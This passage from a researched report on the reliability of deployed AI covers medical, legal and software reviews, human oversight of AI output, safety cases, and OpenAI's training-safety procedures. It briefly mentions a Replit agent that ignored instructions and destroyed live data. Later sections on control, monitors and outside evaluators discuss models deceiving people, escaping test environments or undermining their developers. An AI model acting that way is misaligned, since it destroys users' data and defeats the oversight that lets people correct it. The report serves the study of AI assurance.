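Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones. An agent confined to the development database can ignore instructions as often as before, but it can no longer destroy live data by doing so.

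### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah's pilot combines several of these safeguards. The state waived legal requirements that would have prevented an AI program from handling prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A patient chooses a drug already prescribed by a doctor and answers clinical questions. The AI system, made by Doctronic, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

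Limiting what an AI system is allowed to do rules out some of the most dangerous mistakes. A Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions covers 190 common medications and excludes injectables and drugs for pain or ADHD, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The system can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication, after which the system is supposed to handle that class by itself.

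TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| AI system's decision | Reviewing doctor's opinion | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
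| Pass to a doctor | Thought this was too cautious | 87 |

Without the review, 65 patients in every 1,000 would have received a renewal that a doctor wasn't yet willing to approve. Some of these renewals might have done no harm. A missing lab result may turn out to be normal, and another doctor might not have asked for it. To find out how many of these renewals were real failures, Utah could have several doctors assess the same cases without seeing the system's recommendation, then follow up on the patients.

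Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. In the pilot, doctors agreed with the system on 91% of renewals. The earlier figure was a poor guide to how often doctors would approve renewals because urgent care is a different task and the company reviewed those cases itself.

The staged review can detect common problems but not rare ones. If doctors found no failures in 250 renewals, the failure rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, they would have a 78% chance of seeing none. The key question is how many disagreements Utah will accept before it lets the system work alone. At the pilot's average rate, doctors would disagree with about 22 of every 250 renewals.

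Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and make sure the drug still works. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, worries that vendors could later make major changes to such a system with less scrutiny. The 250 reviews would then be evidence about a version patients no longer use.

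The evidence from Utah doesn't yet justify removing the doctors, so the first half of the fifth premise holds for prescription renewals for now. It fails for small refunds, where a spending cap and a check against the booking record can make an occasional mistake affordable. It holds more firmly for open-ended medical advice, because programs can't reliably check the advice, and limiting the system's permissions can't make a wrong answer harmless.

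## When a person checks the output

The other half of the sceptic's fifth premise is about assistance, in which a person reviews each output before it takes effect. Suppose a system gets a share e of its outputs wrong, and the reviewer misses a share m of those errors. The share of outputs that are wrong and get through is

$$f = e \times m$$

If the system is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves errors in 0.2% of outputs, and one who catches 60% leaves them in 0.8%. A hospital that sends 1,000 letters a day would send two wrong letters with the first reviewer and eight with the second. A supplier can estimate the system's error rate in its own tests, but the share of errors that reviewers miss depends on the hospital's staff and how busy they are, so the hospital has to measure it.

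The formula leaves out the damage a reviewer can do. If she also replaces a share w of the right answers with wrong ones, the rate becomes

$$f = e\,m + (1-e)\,w$$

When the system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of its errors, f is 0.2%. If the reviewer also makes 1% of the right answers wrong, f rises to about 1.2%.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute it to how people divide their attention. For example, a nurse with six other tasks will spend less time checking a system that is nearly always right.

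Rare errors make checking seem pointless. If each check takes five minutes, a reviewer finds an error about every four hours at best when 2% of outputs are wrong, and about every 83 hours when 0.1% are wrong. At the lower rate, she could skim for two weeks without any visible consequence. A large volume of output also leaves less time for each check.

A language model can write equally well whether it is right or wrong, so its reader loses a warning sign that a trainee's muddled note often gives when the trainee doesn't understand a case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluency worsens automation bias, but the studies it identified did not test this directly. There is more evidence about the effect of how hard the output is to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more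 when its output is harder to verify, and junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

A more accurate system does not necessarily make the combination of system and reviewer worse, even if the reviewer reads less carefully. If the system makes errors in 2% of its outputs and a reviewer catches 90% of them, 0.2% of outputs are still wrong after review. If the system's error rate falls to 0.2%, the reviewer could stop reading and the final error rate would be the same. But the hospital would still be paying for a review that caught no errors.

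*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

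Experts did much better in a trial where the AI system was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting the system's error. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a wrong judgement after right advice in only 29. Time pressure didn't change how often they gave in to wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. None of these experiments tested rare and common errors under the same conditions, so the effect of rarity remains uncertain.

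### Doctors with a source-citing assistant

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answers and judged whether the citations supported them. They could then change their own answers.

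CORA helped them, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But even after seeing its answers, they were right less often than CORA. The results below follow from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

The physicians caught about a third of CORA's errors but gave a wrong answer in about a tenth of the cases where CORA was right. CORA alone would have been wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for physicians using it. CORA helped the physicians, but their review added more errors than it removed. Physicians might do better with real patients, whom they can examine and question.

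Citations had opposite effects depending on whether CORA was right. When it was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These groups are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more willing to believe its sources.

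Training people to use AI doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice one group received. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

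### Medicine: the clinics in Nairobi

Early trials that gave doctors language models used written cases. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with an AI opinion, whether it came before or after their own, but they did not clearly beat the AI system alone.

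At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, an AI system checks the clinician instead. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. As they fill in a patient's record, AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red warning that they must acknowledge.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, had an AI tool. Outside doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and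 49% of visits with it.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's warnings left about as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Even when the tool's last assessment of treatment was green, the raters found treatment errors in a third of visits.

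OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. Chance could explain that difference, and most patients didn't answer.

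In a later trial at the same chain, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

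Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28% of cases. Clinicians' failure to use good advice seems to have been a bigger problem here than their reliance on bad advice.

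The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. They also warn that clinicians who rely on such tools for years could lose skill, which a 14-day follow-up can't measure. If a hospital expects its doctors to catch the tool's errors years from now, they need to keep practising without it.

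### Law: citations that don't exist

An invented court case should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can look it up in a minute. Specialist research tools reduce the risk by retrieving real documents before they answer, but they don't remove it. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that leading tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). If 17% of answers contain hallucinations and the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one such answer.

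The Stanford results, published in 2025, describe older versions of these products, so they are poor evidence about the versions lawyers use now. The more recent test on Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues is not comparable because those models had no internet access.

Courts keep finding invented material in legal filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of these decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 cases at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026).

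This count doesn't give an error rate, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* doesn't track all use of AI in court filings. It mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. If people had filed 100,000 documents with the help of AI, 2,184 cases would be 2.2% of them, but if they had filed ten million, it would be 0.02%. The growth could come from more people using AI, from judges and opponents checking more often, or from worse review. The true number of bad filings is also higher than the count, since some go unnoticed.

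The cases do show that whoever filed these documents failed to make a simple check. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Part of the reason may be that the lawyer saves time by not checking, while much of the harm falls on other people. Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained that such blunders waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, according to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*.

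The same failure let the invented references into Deloitte's July 2025 report for the Australian government, although Deloitte has far more resources than a lawyer working alone. The A$439,000 contract was to review the IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

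In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If looking up a reference takes three minutes, a junior employee could check 100 of them in five hours, at a tiny fraction of the fee. Replacing the references took much longer. The department published a corrected version of the report in October 2025, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that it had to publish another in February 2026.

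### Software: twice the code for each reviewer

Programmers submit code changes in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes are added to the product's code. AI tools greatly increase the number of pull requests but don't give reviewers more time to check them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 before the order, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers can't tell exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Their cautious estimate is that it raised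 each adopter's output by about half.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%.

| What a human reviewer did | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
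| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were reviewing more code than ever, but the amount that nobody reviewed had grown ninefold. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests, up from 19%. These reviewers can share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the code, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them.

An approval without comment may simply mean that the code was good. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and service failures, so they can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, tripling the number of changes would triple the number of faulty ones.

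If reviewers also caught a smaller share of the faults, many more would get through. Suppose the company makes 1,000 changes, 2% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 90% of the faults, so two get through. If the company then makes 3,100 changes in the same time and reviewers catch 60% of the faults, about 25 get through, even though the model's error rate is still 2%.

Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For a group they call fleet operators, the review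 rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person and an AI system produced together closed without explicit review.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. A company could automatically accept a spelling correction on a help page and save its reviewers' time for code that handles payments.

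### Comparing the three fields

| Field | How quickly an error shows | Who can check | What a check costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Within minutes, after months or never, since patients also get worse for other reasons | A clinician with access to the patient or the full record | Minutes of a clinician's time, and sometimes a test |
| Law | An invented case shows as soon as somebody looks it up; a misread one may not show until an opponent objects | Anyone with a legal database can check that a case exists, but a lawyer has to check what it means | About a minute for existence, perhaps an hour for meaning |
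| Software | Within minutes if a test fails, but possibly after months if no test covers the fault | Automated tests, and developers who know the code | Little for an existing test, but much more for a careful reading |

Legal citations are the easiest output to check, yet thousands of invented ones have reached the courts. Even an easy check therefore protects people only if someone is required to do it. A law firm could have a program look up every citation and block the filing of any document that contains one it can't find. Its lawyers would then be free to read the cases that do exist.

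Software companies can often undo a bad change within minutes, but a doctor usually can't undo a harmful treatment and may never find out that it was wrong. The doctor therefore gets little feedback on which of the system's answers to distrust, while a developer who approves a change that brings down a website will probably check more carefully next time.

### Finding out whether review works

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. Suppose an insurer tests its claims system on 300 cases without a failure, which puts the error rate below 1%. It then slips 50 known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work, and they find 45. That puts the share they miss below about 20%, so

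$$f < 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.2\%$$

with at least 90% confidence, provided that the reviewers don't spoil right answers. Showing the same rate by testing the system alone would take about 1,500 clean trials. Human review can therefore help a firm prove that its service is reliable, which is what the sceptic says it can't do.

The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. If the insurer plants misspelt names while the system's real errors are subtle misreadings of policies, the 20% figure doesn't measure how well reviewers catch the real errors. Reviewers may also look harder if they know about the test, although an insurer could take advantage of that by planting errors all year.

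Review works best when the reviewer has information that the system lacked or may have ignored. A clerk who compares a refund with the booking record can catch a mistake that the system stated confidently, and a doctor in Utah's prescription pilot can ask for a missing lab result. A reviewer who sees only the model's answer can judge little more than whether it sounds right. Reviewers also need time to check and permission to reject the answer. If a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds for each message and reprimands her for falling behind, the patient can blame her for bad advice, but her approval does not make the advice safer.

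The second half of the fifth premise is therefore false for work that a reviewer can check quickly against a reliable record, as long as the firm makes sure the check happens. It is true when a doctor skims hundreds of fluent answers a day, or when nobody has time to read the code. Between these cases, the answer depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, and a firm that hasn't measured that share can't count human review as evidence that its system is reliable.

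## Safety cases, audits and legal duties

A firm that has tested its system, measured its reviewers and capped what its agent can spend must still decide whether these partial pieces of evidence together justify deployment. In other dangerous industries, engineers make that decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that standards for railways and cars now call for safety cases too, and that makers of medical devices increasingly need them.

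A safety case begins with a claim, for instance that pharmacists catch wrong doses before a refill request goes out. The evidence might be a trial in which pharmacists found all 60 errors that a manager had planted. The argument is the reason this evidence supports the claim, perhaps that the manager copied the errors from the system's own past mistakes. The writer also records reasons for doubt, such as the chance that the pharmacists guessed they were being tested.

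A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A model might fail hacking tests because it can't hack or because the testers gave it poor tools. The results fit both explanations unless someone argues that the tools were good enough.

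### A worked case for a pharmacy

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain's website has an assistant built on a language model from a large developer. The assistant answers customers' messages and drafts refill requests. A pharmacist checks each draft before it goes to the customer's doctor, but the answers go straight to the customer.

The chain first writes down the operating conditions. The assistant's users are adults who ask, in English, about their own prescriptions. It can read a customer's record and put a draft in the pharmacist's queue, but it can't send a request or change a dose. It doesn't handle opioids or injectables, and it must pass any clinical question, such as whether two medicines are safe together, to a pharmacist. It runs on one named version of the model and deals with about 500 drafts and 1,500 messages a day, and 150 of those messages are clinical questions.

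The main claim is that the assistant causes at most one dangerous error every 30 days across the whole chain. A dangerous error is a refill request that leaves the pharmacy with the wrong drug or dose, or an answer that could injure a customer who followed it. The table gives three subclaims and some invented test results.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What the evidence supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
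| Wrong drafts rarely leave the pharmacy | The assistant drafts 3,000 past requests with no dangerous error, and pharmacists catch all 60 planted errors | At most one dangerous request every 40 days | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| The assistant rarely gives a dangerous answer to a clinical question | Out of 1,000 past clinical questions, it wrongly answers ten itself, one of them dangerously | At most 0.7 dangerous answers a day | Customers may word their questions differently now |
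| Staff notice new faults quickly | A pharmacist reads 50 randomly chosen answers a day | A fault in 2% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing within three days | A rarer fault could last for weeks |

The first row multiplies two upper bounds, as in the planted-error test for an insurer. The assistant's error rate is below 0.1% and the pharmacists miss fewer than 5% of errors, so fewer than one draft in 20,000 is both wrong and missed. In the second row, one dangerous answer in 1,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.47%, or at most about 0.7 dangerous answers a day if the assistant answers 150 questions daily.

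The answers are clearly the weakest point, because nobody reads them before the customer does. The evidence on drafts leaves only a quarter of the permitted errors for the answers. To stay within that quarter, the chain would have to show that the assistant gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one in 18,000 clinical questions, which takes 54,000 trials without a dangerous answer. Marking the answers at five minutes each would take 4,500 hours.

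It would be cheaper to let the assistant answer on its own only the questions that customers pick from a menu, such as opening hours and whether an order is ready, and have staff approve its replies to anything a customer types. If two-thirds of customers used the menu, staff would have to review replies to 500 typed messages a day. The chain would also need to measure how well staff catch bad replies, since it has so far tested them only on refill drafts. This is a good reason to start the safety case before launch, when the design can still change.

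The chain then lists the events that would void the case:

- The developer changes the model, or the chain changes the prompt or the source of medicine information.
- The assistant starts to handle another language or class of drug.
- Pharmacists have to check drafts faster than they did in the planted-error trial.
- Staff confirm a dangerous error, or the daily sample shows an unexplained rise in mistakes.

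After any of these, the assistant stops doing the affected job until staff have retested it. Someone therefore needs the authority to switch it off, and the branches need enough staff to do the job without it.

The statistical bounds in the first two rows all hold with at least 85% confidence, but that figure leaves out the doubts in the last column. Some researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety argument, including such doubts. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these methods would be trustworthy in practice. Proponents usually offered one example in which the answer looked plausible. The chain would do better to reduce each doubt directly, for instance by adding last month's clinical questions to the test.

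### How a safety case can mislead

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. His report described a "culture of paper safety" in which people wrote elaborate arguments at the expense of real safety, according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

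The engineer Nancy Leveson criticizes safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hobbs reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call this risk a credible criticism, but they reject the complaint that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development.

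### The dispute over general-purpose models

A pharmacy can list its assistant's jobs, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it. AI developers have therefore mostly written about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential proposal by Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four groups:

- Inability: the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
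- Control: it may be capable, but the measures around it would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: it would behave well even if it could cause one.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The pharmacy's case is mostly a control argument, because it relies on limited permissions and on pharmacists. Such an argument is harder to make for a far more capable model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends safety cases, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

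Feakins and colleagues argue that these developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice behind it. Developers justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that record is no reason to expect it to work for AI if they leave out the techniques those industries use.

Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI developers write safety cases too late. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI developers tend to write one around the decision to release a finished model, and to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because the test planes didn't crash. For a language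 model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data. Habli, who co-wrote both this paper and the earlier defence of safety cases, thought critics were wrong to blame the method for this fault, and he now attributes it to AI developers.

Feakins and colleagues also object to the choice of hazards. Clymer and colleagues consider harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. That leaves out, for example, most of the harm that flattery could do, even though flattery may have the same cause as something much worse. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's pursuit of the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches a billion dollars, and who decides.

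A third objection applies to proposals to write separate safety cases for different stages, such as pretraining. Choices at one stage affect the risks at another, so separate cases could miss a danger that arises from a combination of choices.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record what remains. A named person then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more protection. Their example starts with a model that has learned about weapons in pretraining. RLHF makes it less likely to share that knowledge but doesn't fully prevent it, so the developer adds further safeguards. RLHF may also make the model more sycophantic, and somebody has to accept that risk openly. A pharmacy would benefit from such a record because it would know which faults its supplier had accepted.

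The paper includes a sample safety argument, but nobody has yet used it to decide whether to release a model. The paper also acknowledges that if a model has even a tiny chance of destroying humanity, multiplying probability by severity seems to give an infinite risk. It responds by applying Britain's "reasonably practicable" test. But if the possible loss is infinite, no precaution costs too much, so the test doesn't show when to stop adding precautions.

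### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes an approach closer to established practice. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

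卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. The team that wants to train a model writes the safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
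3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
4. During training, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review each time a model moved from research to internal use, and from internal use to customers. The reviews begin during training, which partly answers the complaint about timing. The proposal does little about the choice of hazards, because it mainly covers models that deceive people or break out of their test environments. A model could pass every review and still give a pharmacy's customers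 wrong answers about antibiotics.

Critics also doubt that the procedure is enough for the dangers it does cover. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that full adoption would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today" but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He would like more people, including the board, to have a veto. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because attempts are more common than successes and so provide evidence sooner.

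### Does writing a safety case bias the writer?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, applies Leveson's objection to AI. He thinks writing safety cases would distort researchers' judgement by putting them "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He would rather they simply collected evidence about the risks.

One of Greenblatt's readers replied that the name of the document hardly matters, because a researcher who would leave an alarming result out of a safety case would probably leave it out of a risk report too. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety, and that people who write a safety case properly gather evidence about risk from the start of development. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Nimrod's safety case was badly flawed even though it came from an industry with established methods.

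Writing a safety case can also expose a gap. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes an expert who had concluded that developers would need a varied group of AI models that don't all share the same faults. The expert said they wouldn't have thought about this without trying to work out what a complete safety case would need.

The dissent report in OpenAI's procedure is probably the best remedy for the bias, because it pays somebody to look for the opposite conclusion. A pharmacy chain could do the same cheaply by asking a pharmacist who had no part in the project to spend two days looking for flaws in the safety case. But dissenters have to feel safe saying what they find. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that OpenAI's decision to fire them has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. Wang had co-led the company's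 safety case programme. This is their own account of a disputed dismissal, but even an unfounded fear of being fired could weaken a dissent report.

David Robinson, another former OpenAI employee, objects to the company's general approach. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its model launches before he resigned. He says the company releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge, and that "the time for trial and error is over", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Learning from failures can be reasonable for a refund agent with a spending cap, where early failures cost little, but it is much harder to defend when one failure could be catastrophic.

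In *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety*, Greenblatt gives developers a less than 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. He also doubts that any of them would hold back from building it because they lacked such a case.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

The pharmacy chain needs facts that only the developer has, because it can't inspect the model's parameters or training data and may not notice an unannounced update. The developer doesn't know that the chain's customers ask about blood thinners, or how many drafts a pharmacist checks in an hour. A sensible division gives each duty to the party that has the information needed to carry it out.

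| Duty | Developer | Pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Name the model version and its known weaknesses | State the users, permitted tasks and definition of failure |
| Test it | Publish general results with the number of trials behind them | Test the whole assistant on its own past cases |
| Manage changes | Give notice before an update and keep the old version available during retesting | Retest whatever the update affects |
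| Learn from failures | Pool reports from all customers and warn them | Record errors and report those that seem to come from the model |

Pooling reports matters most for rare failures. If the model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in a million messages or drafts, a chain that handles 2,000 a day will see it about once every 500 days. If customers notice the mistake and report it, a developer with 1,000 customers of that size would receive about two reports a day and could warn all of them within the week.

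Developers' current documentation mostly covers far larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets rules in California and the European Union. It covers severe risks, including a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI records why it considers these risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Those conditions are similar to the pharmacy's list of voiding events, but a model that gives one customer a fatal dose would fall far below the framework's threshold. The pharmacy can't cite the framework as evidence about doses, so it has to ask for that information in its contract. A small chain may have too little bargaining power to get it.

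### Who checks

If the pharmacy chain approves its own safety case, one optimistic manager could both write and approve it. The chief pharmacist could sign instead, but a busy chief pharmacist may not know how to judge a test of a language model. This shortage of reviewers also exists at a larger scale, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists the limited capacity of developers and regulators to review cases as one of the main obstacles to using them.

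Some developers have begun to let outsiders in. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, checking four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to undermine their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke them to do so.
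- They have not tried to do so when OpenAI's staff use them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

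These checks could give the public good evidence about whether OpenAI's models work against their developers, but they won't produce a failure rate for refill requests. The pharmacy needs its own reviewer for that, and the reviewer has to see the test cases, the errors and the branches at work, as well as the finished document.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence of reliability. Providers of high-risk AI systems must ensure that these systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must also declare each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no figure for "appropriate", and a pharmacist could not judge from a declared accuracy of 98% how dangerous the errors in the other 2% are.

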